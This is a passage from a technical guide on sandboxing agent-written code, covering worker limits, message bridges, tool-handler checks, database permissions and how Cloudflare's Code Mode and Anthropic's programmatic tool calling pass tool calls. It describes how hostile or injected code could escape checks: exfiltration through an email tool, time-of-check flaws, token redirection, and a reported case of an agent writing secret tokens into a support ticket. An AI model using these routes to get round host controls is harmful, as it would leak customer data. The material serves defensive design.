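| Time | The host stops the thread | The host sends a kill signal | The host destroys the whole worker |
| Memory | Node.js, for JavaScript objects only | Linux, if the developer sets a limit | Linux for a container, the hypervisor for a microVM |
| Processes | No separate limit for the thread | Linux, per user account | Linux for a container; a microVM's programs can exhaust only that microVM |
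| Output | The host counts it | The host counts it, or Node.js does for some functions | The host counts it |

A sandbox can limit a program's processor time and its elapsed time. Processor time measures only computation, so a program that waits forever for a reply uses almost none. Elapsed time also includes waiting. Cloudflare's `cpuMs` setting limits processor time, and Codemode adds a timeout of 30 seconds by default. The timer has to run somewhere the program can't block. The timeout in Cloudflare's browser version of Codemode can't stop a tight endless loop, because the loop keeps the browser from running the timer.

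The memory limits on a Node.js thread don't cover large blocks of raw data. According to the Node.js documentation, the whole process, which here is the agent's server, may still crash when memory runs out. Containers can have a firmer limit, but Docker applies one only if the developer sets it. A microVM gets a fixed amount of memory when it starts.

On Linux, an account's process limit counts every process running under it, which is another reason to give each worker its own account. An isolate can't start operating-system processes, but Cloudflare limits how many different Dynamic Workers can be busy at once, normally to four for each request to the parent.

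**Output.** A program that prints forever can fill the host's memory if the host keeps everything it reads. Some Node.js functions for running a command stop the program after 1 MB of output by default. The `spawn()` function in the earlier example has no such limit, so the host has to count the bytes itself. The host also has to keep reading until the output reaches the limit, because the pipe between worker and host holds only a small amount. A program that fills the pipe will wait until the host reads more, which can look like a crash.

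When a child process exceeds its time limit, Node.js by default sends SIGTERM, a signal that requests an exit but that the program can ignore. Node.js then marks the process as "killed" even if it is still running, because the label means only that the signal was delivered. Some functions also make the host wait for the program to finish, so a program that ignores SIGTERM can stop the server from responding to all users. The host should use the versions that don't wait and send SIGKILL, which a program can't ignore.

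SIGKILL ends only the process that receives it, so on Linux any other processes the program started keep running. The host can put the program in a process group and kill the group, but a hostile program can move its child processes out of it. Destroying the container or microVM is more reliable because it ends everything inside.

### A fresh worker or a reused one

A worker that has already run a program is no longer empty. Its memory may hold the last customer's orders, its scratch directory may contain files, and a process may still be running in the background. For example, n8n's task runners had flaws involving leftover memory.

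A hostile program can also alter the worker so that it leaks data from later users. Suppose it replaces Python's built-in `sum` with a function that returns the right answer but saves a copy of the numbers. The next customer's refund program runs normally, and a later program collects the copies. Clearing variables between runs isn't a reliable fix, because the clearing code runs in an interpreter that the hostile program may have changed.

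Node.js recommends keeping a pool of threads and reusing them across tasks, because creating a thread can take longer than running the task. That advice is for trusted code doing heavy computation. For code from a language model, Varda and Pai recommend a new isolate each time.

Cloudflare supports both approaches. The `load()` function always creates a new worker, whereas `get()` takes an identifier and may return a worker that is already running with that identifier. The identifier has to change whenever the code or its settings change. If a developer used the customer's name as the identifier, Cloudflare might run the previous program, with that program's access, instead of the new one. Cloudflare recommends `load()` for code that a model writes for a single use.

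Cloudflare reports that its Python workers start much more slowly than its JavaScript ones and strongly recommends JavaScript for one-off programs. A developer who needs Python on another platform can keep a few workers ready with the interpreter loaded but no job data. The host destroys each worker after it runs one program. This removes most of the startup delay without reusing any worker.

Some systems save a snapshot of a running microVM and start each new worker from a copy. The snapshot has to come from a microVM that has never held a secret, or every worker will start with that secret in memory. Each worker also needs new random data after it starts, since identical copies can otherwise produce the same "random" numbers.

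Reusing a worker is reasonable when one user is analysing data over several steps and wants to keep variables from earlier steps. The worker should then serve only that user and session. Reuse still carries a risk, because a program that follows a planted instruction in the first step can affect every later step.

### Checking from inside

The developer now needs to confirm that the settings did what they were supposed to. The best way is to run a short program in the worker that reports what it finds:

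- the names of all environment variables
- the number of open file descriptors
- the mounted directories and the working directory
- the user account and its groups
- the result of one web request, one name lookup and one request to the metadata address

The program should print variable names but not their values, so that a failed check doesn't copy a password into a log. It has to start through the same code as a real job, because a test with its own launcher could pass while the production launcher still hands over every variable.

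The developer compares the report with a written list of what it should contain and investigates any difference. Some differences are harmless, such as the `LC_CTYPE` variable that Python may add when it starts with an empty environment. Others show that a default has changed, so the developer should repeat the check after every update to the server, the image or the language.

A Node.js thread with an empty `env` passes a check of its environment variables but can still reach every file on the server. A report that covers more than the variables can still miss a secret in an unexpected place, so developers also plant fake secrets and search for them.

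### The refund worker before and after

Suppose the refund agent runs on a rented cloud server with an ordinary setup. The server has 31 environment variables, and four of them are secrets: the database password and the keys for payments, the language model and sending email. A settings file holds a fifth secret, for the backup storage, and the metadata service supplies a sixth, a temporary cloud credential.

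The middle column of the table shows what the program gets if the server starts it as a child process with default settings. The right-hand column shows what the same program gets in a fresh microVM with no network card.

| What the program has | Default child process | Empty microVM with named items |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | 31 | 1 (`LANG`) |
| Host directories it can read | At least 3 (application, settings, home) | 0 |
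| Files supplied for the job | 1 (the program) | 2 (the program and the 20 customer numbers) |
| Open channels | 3 (input, output, errors) | 3 (output, errors, message bridge) |
| Network destinations | Any | 0 |
| DNS servers | 1 | 0 |
| Metadata services | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 (`get_orders`) |
| Limits | 0 | 4 (30 seconds, 256 MB of memory, 16 processes, 10 KB of output) |
| Secrets it can read | 6 | 0 |

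The developer added one variable, two files, three channels and one tool to the microVM. A colleague can review these seven items in a few minutes and ask why each is there. The limits are generous for a job that handles 1,000 rows and prints one line, so a legitimate program should never reach them.

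## Passing tool calls over a message bridge

The refund worker starts with 20 customer numbers and cannot look up orders itself, so it has to send the host a request over the message bridge and wait for the answer. A basic bridge takes about 30 lines of code. The harder parts are deciding what kinds of data it may carry and handling calls that fail, arrive late or never finish.

### Building a minimal bridge

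The code below is in JavaScript, where a *promise* is an object that stands for a result that hasn't arrived yet. Python's equivalent is a future. The Python refund program could use a simpler bridge because it makes one call at a time, so each stub can wait for its reply.

The developer starts with the tool's schema, a structured description of its name and inputs:

```
{
  "name": "get_orders",
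  "description": "List one customer's orders",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "customer_id": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

From this the host generates a stub for the worker and a short declaration for the model, which tells the model what the function is called and what to pass it. Varda and Pai write the declarations in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that labels values with their types, and include the tool's description as a comment. The stub is a single line:

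```
const get_orders = (args) => callHost("get_orders", args);
```

Cloudflare renames the tool `my-server.list-items` to `my_server_list_items` because JavaScript function names can't contain hyphens or dots. Two tools whose names differ only in punctuation could then get the same stub name, so the host should check for duplicates.

All the stubs share `callHost`, which sends the request and records it in a table of pending calls. A second function handles the replies:

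```
const pending = new Map();
let nextId = 1;

function callHost(tool, args) {
  return new Promise((resolve, reject) => {
    const id = nextId++;
    send({ id, tool, args });
    pending.set(id, { resolve, reject });
  });
}

function onReply({ id, result, error }) {
  const call = pending.get(id);
  if (!call) return;
  pending.delete(id);
  if (error) call.reject(new Error(error));
  else call.resolve(result);
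}
```

The stub can safely send a call before recording it here because JavaScript finishes the current function before it handles a reply. In a language where another thread might receive the reply, the stub should record the call first.

The host has a table of tool handlers and runs this function for each request, after checking that the message has the three expected fields:

```
const handlers = new Map([["get_orders", getOrders]]);

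async function onRequest({ id, tool, args }) {
  try {
    const handler = handlers.get(tool);
    if (!handler) throw new Error("unknown tool");
    reply({ id, result: await handler(args) });
  } catch (error) {
    log(id, error);
    reply({ id, error: "The tool call failed" });
  }
}
```

The handler, `getOrders`, uses the host's database connection and returns the rows. The handler table is a `Map` because an ordinary JavaScript object also has built-in properties, such as `constructor`, that a request could name.

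Back in the worker, `onReply` finds the pending call with the same id and resolves its promise, so the program continues with the rows. If the reply contains an error, the line that made the call raises an exception.

The ids become useful when a program makes several calls at once:

```
const [first, second] = await Promise.all([
  get_orders({ customer_id: 1047 }),
  get_orders({ customer_id: 1048 })
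]);
```

Suppose the database answers the second lookup sooner. These are the messages, with one order in each reply to keep them short:

| Step | Direction | Message | Ids still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker to host | `{"id":1,"tool":"get_orders","args":{"customer_id":1047}}` | 1 |
| 2 | Worker to host | `{"id":2,"tool":"get_orders","args":{"customer_id":1048}}` | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Host to worker | `{"id":2,"result":[{"order":"B310","refunded":15}]}` | 1 |
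| 4 | Host to worker | `{"id":1,"result":[{"order":"A902","refunded":40}]}` | None |

`Promise.all` waits for both promises and returns the results in the order of the calls, so `first` contains order A902 even though its reply arrived last. A bridge that matched replies to calls by arrival order would give each customer the other's refunds. The grand total would still be right, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

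A pipe carries a stream of bytes with no boundaries between messages, so the simplest way to send messages over one is to write each as a single line of JSON. The bridge also needs a channel separate from the program's printed output, or a stray print statement could corrupt a message.

The program runs in the same worker as the stubs, so it can replace them or write to the channel directly. The host therefore has to assume that hostile code wrote every message. Checks inside a stub can give the model helpful error messages, but only the tool handler can decide whether to allow a request.

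### What can cross the bridge

A bridge should carry only copies of data. JSON does this by turning values into text. *Structured cloning*, which Node.js uses for messages between threads, copies more types of value directly. The Node.js worker threads documentation lists the main differences from JSON, and the table also shows how JSON handles the same values.

| Value | JSON | Structured cloning in Node.js |
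|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary numbers, lists, plain objects | Copied | Copied |
| Date | Becomes text | Copied as a date |
| Map or set | Becomes an empty object | Copied |
| Very large integer (`BigInt`) | Error | Copied |
| Object that contains itself | Error | Copied |
| Function inside an object | Left out without warning | Error |
| Object made from a class | Loses its methods | Loses its methods |
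| Shared memory | Becomes an empty object | Both sides use the same memory |

Both formats can lose data without an error. Structured cloning turns a Node.js `URL` object into an empty object. When JavaScript reads JSON, it can round whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. A lookup with a rounded customer number could return the wrong customer's orders, so the bridge should send long ids as text.

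A database client can't cross the bridge in working form. It depends on functions and an open connection, so structured cloning normally fails with an error. JSON serialization may also fail, or it may drop the functions and copy the client's settings, which could include the password. This is most likely to happen by accident, when a handler returns a large object with the client nested inside it.

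Like the worker's start-up data, ordinary records need trimming. The handler should build a new object with only the fields the program needs, which here are the order number and the refunded amount.

Cloudflare's system for calls between workers uses remote procedure calls (RPC), in which code calls what looks like a local function but the work happens somewhere else. Cloudflare explains that if one side passes a function, the other side can call it, and each call goes back to the sender. A handler that returned an object with a `delete` function would therefore let the program call `delete` on the host. Passing functions is useful between two trusted services, but a bridge for hostile code should send only data.

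### Shared memory and transferred ports

Node.js threads can share a block of memory, which avoids copying large amounts of data but lets the sender change a request while the host is reading it. Ordinary messages don't have this problem, because Node.js copies each message when a thread posts it, and the sender can't change the copy.

Suppose the program puts customer number 1047 in shared memory and asks for that customer's orders. The handler checks that 1047 belongs to the job, then reads the number again to build the database query. If the program changes the number between those two reads, the handler looks up a customer it never checked. A host that needs shared memory for speed should copy each request into its own memory once, then check and use only that copy.

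Shared memory can also provide the precise clock that a Spectre attack needs, because one thread can continuously increment a counter there while another reads it.

A Node.js thread can send another thread a port, which is one end of a message channel, inside a message. The two threads then have a second channel that bypasses the bridge's size limits and logs unless the developer adds them to that channel too.

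Node.js also lets threads transfer open file handles. If a handler returned one, the program could read the file without opening it. Threads can't transfer network connections this way, but a Node.js host can pass one to a child process.

Node.js threads can also bypass the bridge by joining a broadcast channel whose name they know, or by sending a message to another thread using its ID number. An isolate, or a separate process started without Node.js's own message channel, can do neither. One JSON message per line also can't carry a port, a file handle or shared memory, so this format is the better default for code from a language model.

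### When a call goes wrong

Suppose the seventh lookup hangs because another job has locked the orders table. The host should give each call a shorter time limit than the whole run, so the program has time to handle the error. When a call times out, the handler should also cancel the database query. Otherwise, abandoned queries will keep using connections that the agent's other jobs need.

A timeout doesn't show whether the host did the work. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice. The repeated call has a new id, so the host can't use the id to detect the repeat. OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where possible, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect. A refund handler could record that it has refunded order B310 and return the earlier result if it receives the same request again.

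A program may also stop needing a result. If one call inside `Promise.all` fails, the program gets the error at once while the other calls keep running. The worker can send a cancel message with the id of each call it no longer needs. The host may have finished the work by the time the message arrives, so a cancelled call may still have taken effect.

Both the worker and the host need to check ids. The worker ignores a reply whose id isn't in its pending table, as `onReply` does above. The host can require each new id to be higher than the last one, which rules out duplicates without keeping a list. It also needs its own record of running calls, because a hostile program can change the worker's table. Every worker starts counting from 1, so the host has to keep a separate record for each worker and identify the worker by the channel a message came from.

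If a worker dies during a call, the host detects that the channel has closed. The host should then cancel that worker's calls and return an error to the model, which would otherwise wait indefinitely. The error should list any changes the program had already made, such as refunds, so the model doesn't repeat them in its next attempt.

The host may still receive messages from a worker that has stopped, because Node.js delivers all of a thread's messages before reporting that the thread has exited. The handler may also finish after the channel has closed, and sending the result can then raise an error. The host has to catch this error, because an uncaught error stops a Node.js server by default.

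Very large messages can exhaust the host's memory. The host should count bytes as they arrive and close the channel if a message exceeds a set limit, before parsing it. A request for one customer's orders takes less than 100 bytes, so a limit of 10 KB is generous. The host should also limit how many calls can be pending at once, since a million small requests can also exhaust its memory.

Replies need a size limit too. If a customer's order list is too long, the host should return an error instead of cutting the list short, because the program would add up the partial list and print the wrong total without any warning. A tool that may return long lists can send them in pages.

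Error messages can also leak information. A database error may contain a server address, a table name or part of a query. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends removing sensitive details from errors and blocking oversized inputs. The host code above writes the full error to its own log and sends the worker a fixed sentence.

If a result arrives after the run has ended, the host should discard it, or record it if the call changed something. When a worker is reused and the next program also starts its ids at 1, a late result could resolve that program's first call with another customer's orders. Using a new worker and channel for each run avoids this. A host that reuses workers should add a run number to every message and reject any message from an earlier run.

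### Cloudflare's dispatcher

In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the host is the developer's application running on Cloudflare, and the worker is an isolate. Cloudflare's *Code Mode Example* follows one run from start to finish. The model has a single tool that accepts JavaScript, and the tool's description contains type declarations for all the real tools. Code Mode cleans up the model's program and runs it in a new isolate. The cleanup includes removing the formatting marks models often put around code.

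Inside the isolate, one object named `codemode` acts as the stub for every tool. It catches whatever function name the program uses and passes it to a dispatcher in the host. If the refund program calls `codemode.get_orders({ customer_id: 1047 })`, the dispatcher receives a remote procedure call like this:

```
call("get_orders", '[{"customer_id":1047}]')
```

According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, the arguments arrive as text and the dispatcher returns text containing a result or an error. Text can't contain a working function, so this avoids the risk from returned functions, which Cloudflare's RPC system would otherwise allow. The RPC system matches each reply to its call, so the dispatcher doesn't need ids.

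The dispatcher then runs the real `get_orders` function in the host. That function adds any access token the database or outside service requires. When the program finishes, Code Mode returns its result and printed output to the model.

Code Mode doesn't always check the arguments against the tool's schema. The version for Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, checks them when a schema is available, but the package's main version and its browser version don't. A developer who switches from the AI SDK version to either of the others could lose the checks without seeing an error, so the tool handler should also check the arguments.

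The bridge can also be used with sandboxes other than Cloudflare's isolates. Cloudflare (2026) introduced a small interface that lets developers run the code in a different sandbox. OpenClaw, an open-source agent with its own code mode, also uses one bridge with two sandboxes. Its default, Node.js's vm module inside a worker thread, is meant only for trusted code. The host controls permissions with both sandboxes, but that doesn't help if a program escapes the weaker vm sandbox.

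### Pausing a run for approval

Some calls need a person's approval before they run. Suppose the program totals the refunds and then calls a tool to pay one that the agent missed. Code Mode's simpler version leaves out any tool that needs approval. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a newer version that can pause the run for hours while it waits for approval.

This version connects the program to outside services through *connectors*, which run on the host and hold the credentials. The host numbers each connector call and records its arguments and result in a database. When the program reaches the refund call, the host records the request as pending and stops the isolate. The application then shows a person the tool's name and arguments.

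If the person approves, Code Mode runs the whole program again in a new isolate. The 20 lookups return their recorded results without querying the orders database. When the program reaches the refund again, the host carries it out. The model doesn't have to write code for pausing or resuming. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion, adds exposure controls for MCP* (2026) announces a way for a host to start these runs directly, without a particular AI library.

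Replaying the program works only if it makes the same calls in the same order. Two lookups started with `Promise.all` may reach the host in a different order the second time, and Code Mode then stops the run with an error. A program that may need approval should therefore make its calls one at a time. Clocks and random numbers can cause the same failure, so Code Mode provides a function that records such a value once and reuses it.

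Each recorded value is also limited to 1,000,000 characters. Code Mode stops the run if a value is longer, because a shortened copy would give the program different data on the second run.

The log doesn't always show whether a call took effect. Code Mode marks a call as "executing" before the call starts and as "applied" after recording the result. If the host crashes in between, a call such as a refund may or may not have gone through. The developer has to check with the payments service before retrying it.

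### Anthropic's pause and resume

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling puts the worker in Anthropic's container and leaves the host on the developer's server. Claude writes a Python program, and Anthropic runs it. When the program calls a tool, Anthropic pauses the program and returns a tool request through its ordinary API. For the refund job, the main part of that response would look like this:

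```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_07",
  "name": "get_orders",
  "input": { "customer_id": 1047 },
  "caller": {
    "type": "code_execution_20260120",
    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_01"
  }
}
```

The `id`, `name` and `input` fields correspond to the id, tool name and arguments in the minimal bridge. The `caller` field identifies the program run that made the request. The response also includes the container's id.

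The developer's server queries the database and sends back the result under the same id:

```
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_07",
  "content": "[{\"order\":\"A902\",\"refunded\":40}]"
}
```

This result goes inside a new API request, which must also contain the conversation so far, the list of tools and the container's id. Anthropic rejects the request if the id is missing. The message that carries the result can't contain any other text, and the result must be text, so a tool can't return an image to the program.

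The program then continues from the line where it stopped. If it makes another call, the server repeats the exchange. When the program ends, Claude reads what it printed and writes the answer.

When several calls are pending at once, the server has to return all their results in one message, so a fast lookup waits for the slowest call in its group. The ids are still needed to match each result to its call.

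After about four minutes without a result, the program gets a timeout error, and Claude usually tries the call again. A server that takes five minutes to issue a refund could easily receive a second request for the same refund. The response contains an expiry time for the container, but it falls after the call has timed out, so developers shouldn't use it as their deadline.

Anthropic also warns developers to validate tool results that come from outside sources. A note in an order row becomes dangerous if the program runs it as code instead of treating it as text. This is one more reason to keep credentials out of the container.

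OpenAI uses a similar design with JavaScript. Each program runs in a fresh V8 isolate and pauses when it needs a function on the developer's server. Each request includes a `caller` value that the server must return unchanged so that OpenAI can resume the right program. OpenAI also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even though its own runtime produced the request.

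### Credentials, data and cost

Both Code Mode and Anthropic's design keep tool credentials out of the worker, but they differ in which company's systems handle the credentials and the customers' data.

| | Code Mode | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | In the developer's application, on Cloudflare | On the developer's server |
| Order rows | In the application and the isolate, both on Cloudflare; also in the log if the run uses connectors | On the developer's server and in Anthropic's container |
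| What the model reads | The program's result and printed output | The program's printed output |
| Cost of one call | One remote procedure call within Cloudflare, plus the tool's own work | One exchange with Anthropic's API over the internet, plus the tool's own work |
| Default time limit | 60 seconds for a run (30 on Cloudflare's older pages) | About four minutes for a call |

With Anthropic's version, the password stays on the developer's server, but the order rows go to Anthropic's systems even when they're kept out of the model's context. Anthropic may retain container data for up to 30 days, and the feature isn't eligible for its zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI's version supports zero retention, depending on the organisation's settings and the other tools in the request.

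Code Mode puts both the password and the rows on Cloudflare. If a developer's application already runs there, using Code Mode doesn't add another company that handles them. If the model comes from another vendor, that vendor receives only the program's output. The version with approvals keeps more data because its log stores call results and, by default, retains the last 50 finished runs. For large lookups that are safe to repeat, a developer can tell Code Mode to run the call again instead of storing the result.

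The delay per call depends on how the program makes its lookups. With Anthropic's approach, a loop that makes 20 lookups one after another needs 20 exchanges over the internet. If each adds 100 milliseconds, the job takes two seconds longer. A program that starts all 20 lookups together may need only one exchange. Code Mode avoids this delay because the isolate and the host run in the same place, so the loop takes little longer than the database queries.

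Neither design runs the model again between calls. Anthropic reports typical token savings of 20% to 40% on customer requests that define 10 to 49 tools. Cloudflare claims savings of up to 80% for Code Mode, but its example page doesn't describe a test that produced that figure.

A company that can't send customers' orders to either provider has to run its own worker and bridge. Anthropic says this option is complex to build and maintain, mainly because the developer must manage both the sandbox and the communication with it. The refund agent needs only one read-only tool and short replies, so its bridge can stay close to the minimal version, with limits and error handling added. The work grows quickly once tools can change data or wait for approval, so a managed service saves much more effort in those cases.

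## Deciding what the host will do for the worker

The message bridge keeps the database password away from the refund program, but if the tool handler runs any query it receives, the program can still read or delete whatever the password gives access to. So the developer also has to limit what each handler will do.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early version of this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

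The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

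Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, an object that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of the file's name, and couldn't give it a capability for the billing file without already having one.

A tool handler is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the database password and looks up whichever customer the program specifies. The host can apply Hardy's remedy by numbering the job's customers from 1 to 20 and accepting only those numbers, so the program cannot refer to any other customer. Cloudflare's bindings, the ready-made objects a worker receives in place of network access, work on the same principle. In Varda and Pai's example, the parent attaches fixed properties when it creates a binding, and these could include the account whose data the binding may use.

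### What a handler checks

Suppose the company runs its refund agent for many online shops and keeps all their orders in one table. Each shop is a *tenant*, a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from the others'. A careful handler for `get_orders` could look like this:

```
async function getOrders(run, args) {
  if (!run.tools.has("get_orders")) throw new Error("refused");
  const { customer_id } = ordersInput.parse(args);
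  if (!run.customers.has(customer_id)) throw new Error("refused");
  if (run.callsLeft < 1) throw new Error("refused");
  run.callsLeft -= 1;
  const { rows } = await db.query(ORDERS_SQL, [run.shopId, customer_id]);
  return rows.map((r) => ({ order: r.order_no, refunded: r.refunded }));
}
```

Here `run` is the host's own record of the job, which the host looks up using the channel the message arrived on. If the record is missing, the call fails.

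The handler first checks that the tool is on this run's list. The agent can issue refunds in other jobs, but a job that only totals refunds has no reason to call the tool that issues them. Anthropic's API has a setting for which tools Claude may call from a program, but Anthropic describes it as guiding Claude, so a developer who needs a firm rule should check the `caller` field on each request.

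Next, the handler checks the arguments against the schema. JSON Schema, the usual format for these descriptions, allows fields that the developer didn't list by default. An unexpected `shop_id` could then pass the check and reach code that uses it, so the schema should forbid extra fields. Anthropic's strict mode, which makes the model's arguments match the schema, doesn't work for calls made from a program, so the handler has to do this check itself.

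The shop comes from `run`, which the host filled in when the user logged in. If it came from the message, a hostile program could write another shop's number. The handler also checks that the customer belongs to this job. Knowing which agent made a call isn't enough for either check, because the same agent serves every shop. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that the Open Agent Passport, a system for authorising tool calls, has this limit because it authenticates the agent but not the end user behind each message.

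The fourth check limits the number of calls. The refund job needs 20 lookups, so a limit of 25 leaves room for a few retries. The handler counts each call before it queries the database. If it counted afterwards, a program could start 1,000 lookups at once and all of them would pass. A tool that pays refunds also needs a limit on the total amount, and the host should keep that total across runs so that a program can't reset the limit by starting another job.

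Risky writes also need a person's approval. `get_orders` only reads, so it skips this step. Approval comes last so that nobody has to consider a request the host would refuse anyway. The person should see the tool's name and the exact arguments, not a description that the program wrote.

Asking for approval too often is also a problem. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that developers routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and having it stop constantly for approval. If the first four checks are strict, the host can ask for approval only for the few calls that move money or delete data.

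### Using the value that passed the check

The handler uses the same `customer_id` variable in both the check and the query. If it checked one value and used another, it would have what security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Shared memory can cause this flaw, and so can two pieces of code that interpret a message differently. For example, a checker and a database library might use different values when a field appears twice.

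Waiting for approval makes the gap between checking a request and acting on it much longer. Suppose the host checks that nobody has refunded order B310, then waits two hours for a manager to approve the refund. Another agent may pay the refund in the meantime. The handler should check the order again in the same database transaction that records the refund, so that nothing can change between the two steps.

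*Insuring Every Action* (2026) builds this rule into its permission tokens. Each token contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact action and another of the data used to make the decision. If the action or the data has changed, the token no longer authorises the action.

Cloudflare warns that when Code Mode replays a program after approval, a clock reading or random number can change an action's arguments. A handler that pays refunds should therefore compare the new arguments with the approved ones before sending any money.

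### Three ways to query the orders table

The checks above limit a tool that answers one narrow question. Many developers instead give the model a tool that accepts any SQL query, like the example tool in Anthropic's documentation. Checking a query against that tool's schema can show that it is text, but not what it will do, so safety depends on the permissions of the database account that runs it.

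An administrator account is the worst choice because it lets the program read, change or delete every shop's orders and any passwords or tokens in other tables. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a full superuser can also read files on the database server and start programs there, although hosted services usually don't allow this.

A safer design combines a read-only role, which is a database account that can only read certain tables, with row-level rules. The database applies these rules to every query, for example to allow "only rows belonging to this shop". The program can still read every permitted column for all of the shop's customers, not just the 20 in the job. It can usually also list the names of other tables and slow the database down with resource-heavy queries.

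Row-level rules also have gaps. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with a bypass permission always skip the rules, and a table's owner normally does too. Many applications connect as the owner because the same account created the tables, so a developer can write rules that never apply. Some functions run with their creator's permissions and can return rows that the caller couldn't read directly.

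The rule also depends on which shop the connection is serving. A common approach is to store the shop's number in a connection setting, but a program that can send arbitrary SQL can change that setting and read another shop's rows. A separate role for each shop avoids this, as long as the host logs in directly as that role and the role can't switch to another one. A program may also be able to turn off a read-only setting on the connection, so the role itself should not have write permission.

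The third option is the fixed query in `ORDERS_SQL`:

```
SELECT order_no, refunded
FROM orders
WHERE shop_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

This is a *parameterised* query, meaning the host sends the two values separately from the SQL. The database treats them only as values, so they can't change what the query does. If the handler pasted the customer number into the query text instead, a program that got past the schema check could add its own SQL.

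| Tool | What hostile code can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Free SQL, administrator account | Every table for every shop, and possibly files on the database server | Everything in the database, and possibly the server itself |
| Free SQL, read-only role with working row-level rules | All permitted columns for all of one shop's customers, plus anything that privileged functions return | No table data, unless a privileged function allows it |
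| Fixed parameterised query with the checks above | Order numbers and refunded amounts for the job's 20 customers, about 1,000 rows | Nothing |

The fixed query is clearly best for the refund job. The handler should still run it under a read-only role, so that a mistake in the handler exposes less. The developer could narrow the tool further by having the database do the sum, so hostile code would get 20 totals instead of 1,000 rows.

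An agent that answers open-ended business questions needs to run arbitrary SQL, because nobody can write a tool for every question in advance. The safest way to allow this is to give the agent a separate database containing only one shop's data and the columns it needs. Row-level rules matter much less there, since the database has no other shop's rows.

### Results, errors and links

The handler above names the two fields it returns, even though the query already selects only those two. If someone later changes the query to fetch all columns, the program still won't get customers' addresses or phone numbers.

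The fixed error message in the minimal bridge also protects credentials, because some database libraries put the full connection address, which can contain the username and password, in their errors. A stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when something failed, can reveal file paths and software versions. With Anthropic's version, the developer's server has to replace the error text, because any error it returns goes straight to the running program.

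Even short errors can reveal information. If the handler returned "no such customer" for some numbers and "not your customer" for others, a program could work out which customer numbers exist. The handler above returns the same error in both cases.

A tool that reads logs can expose secrets from other parts of the server. For example, a developer fixing a bug may have logged full web requests, including the headers that carry access tokens. Removing secrets before writing the log is safer than filtering the log when a program reads it, because the filter has to recognise every format a secret might take.

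Signed links are also credentials, although they look like ordinary web addresses. A storage service may provide a link that lets anyone who has it download an invoice until the link expires. If the refund program needs one figure from the invoice, the handler can open the file and return that figure. If the program has to pass the link to a customer, the link should cover one file and expire quickly. Developers can test all these paths by planting fake secrets in them.

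### Reading with one tool and sending with another

Suppose the refund job also has to email its total to the shop's manager, so the developer adds a `send_email` tool that accepts any address. A hostile program can now read all 1,000 rows with `get_orders` and email them to an attacker. Both calls fit their schemas and use tools on the run's list, and the program never leaves the sandbox or learns a password.

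Ordinary programs have the same structure. In an example from Cloudflare's documentation, a program looks up the weather with one tool and emails the result with another. The email tool accepts any text as the recipient, which is harmless for weather data but would be dangerous if the first tool read customer records.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites work by Bhattarai and Vu that describes a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. The support ticket that starts a refund job may supply the untrusted text, so adding an email tool completes the combination.

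Many tools can send data even though their names don't suggest it. A web search passes its search terms to another company. A tool that fetches web pages can put data in the address it requests. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent wrote secret tokens into a support ticket that the attacker could read. A developer reviewing a list of tools should ask who can see the result of each call.

Limiting what the program can choose to send, and to whom, protects customer data better than scanning outgoing messages. Scanning helps catch accidental leaks, but a hostile program can encode the data in a form the scanner doesn't recognise. For the refund job, the host can take the manager's address from its own records, and the email tool can accept a single number that the host puts into a fixed message. A hostile program could still send a false total or hide a little information in the number,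 but only the manager would receive the message.

If the program has to write free text to outside addresses, the host can split the job into two runs. The first reads the orders and produces the total. The second can send email, but it receives only the total and has no access to the orders. The split is less convenient when the message depends on details in the orders, and a person may then need to approve the full text and the recipient.

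### When Cloudflare's bindings protect API keys

With Cloudflare's bindings, the supervisor outside the sandbox holds the access tokens. Varda and Pai conclude, under the heading "No API keys to leak", that the AI therefore "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys".

The claim holds for a particular key if the key stays with the supervisor, no handler returns it, the supervisor sends it only to the intended service, and the program can't escape its isolate. These conditions are easy to meet for a tool like `get_orders`. The claim doesn't cover misuse of the key or other keys in the data. If a support ticket contains a customer's API key, a program that can read the ticket can print the key.

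Broader handlers are riskier. Cloudflare's documentation includes a sample in which the program chooses the method and path of a web request and the host adds the token. The sample joins the service's address and the program's path as plain text, without adding a slash between them. Unless other code checks the path first, a path that doesn't begin with a slash could change the server name, and the host would send the token to the wrong server. A safer handler builds the complete address, confirms that it points to the expected server and only then adds the token. It should also refuse redirects, because some software forwards tokens to the new address.

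If the host fixes only the address, the program can still use the whole service. Some services create and return a new API key on request, so a program that can choose any path may be able to get a new key and print it, even though the original never left the host. Letting a program choose any method and path is therefore much like letting it run any SQL. The developer should list the allowed requests one by one, or issue a token that permits only those requests.

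Cloudflare's newer documentation makes a narrower claim, that the generated code never receives the credentials or the client objects that use them. That claim is easier to defend because it covers only what enters the worker, not what a handler might later return.

### Evidence for checking every action

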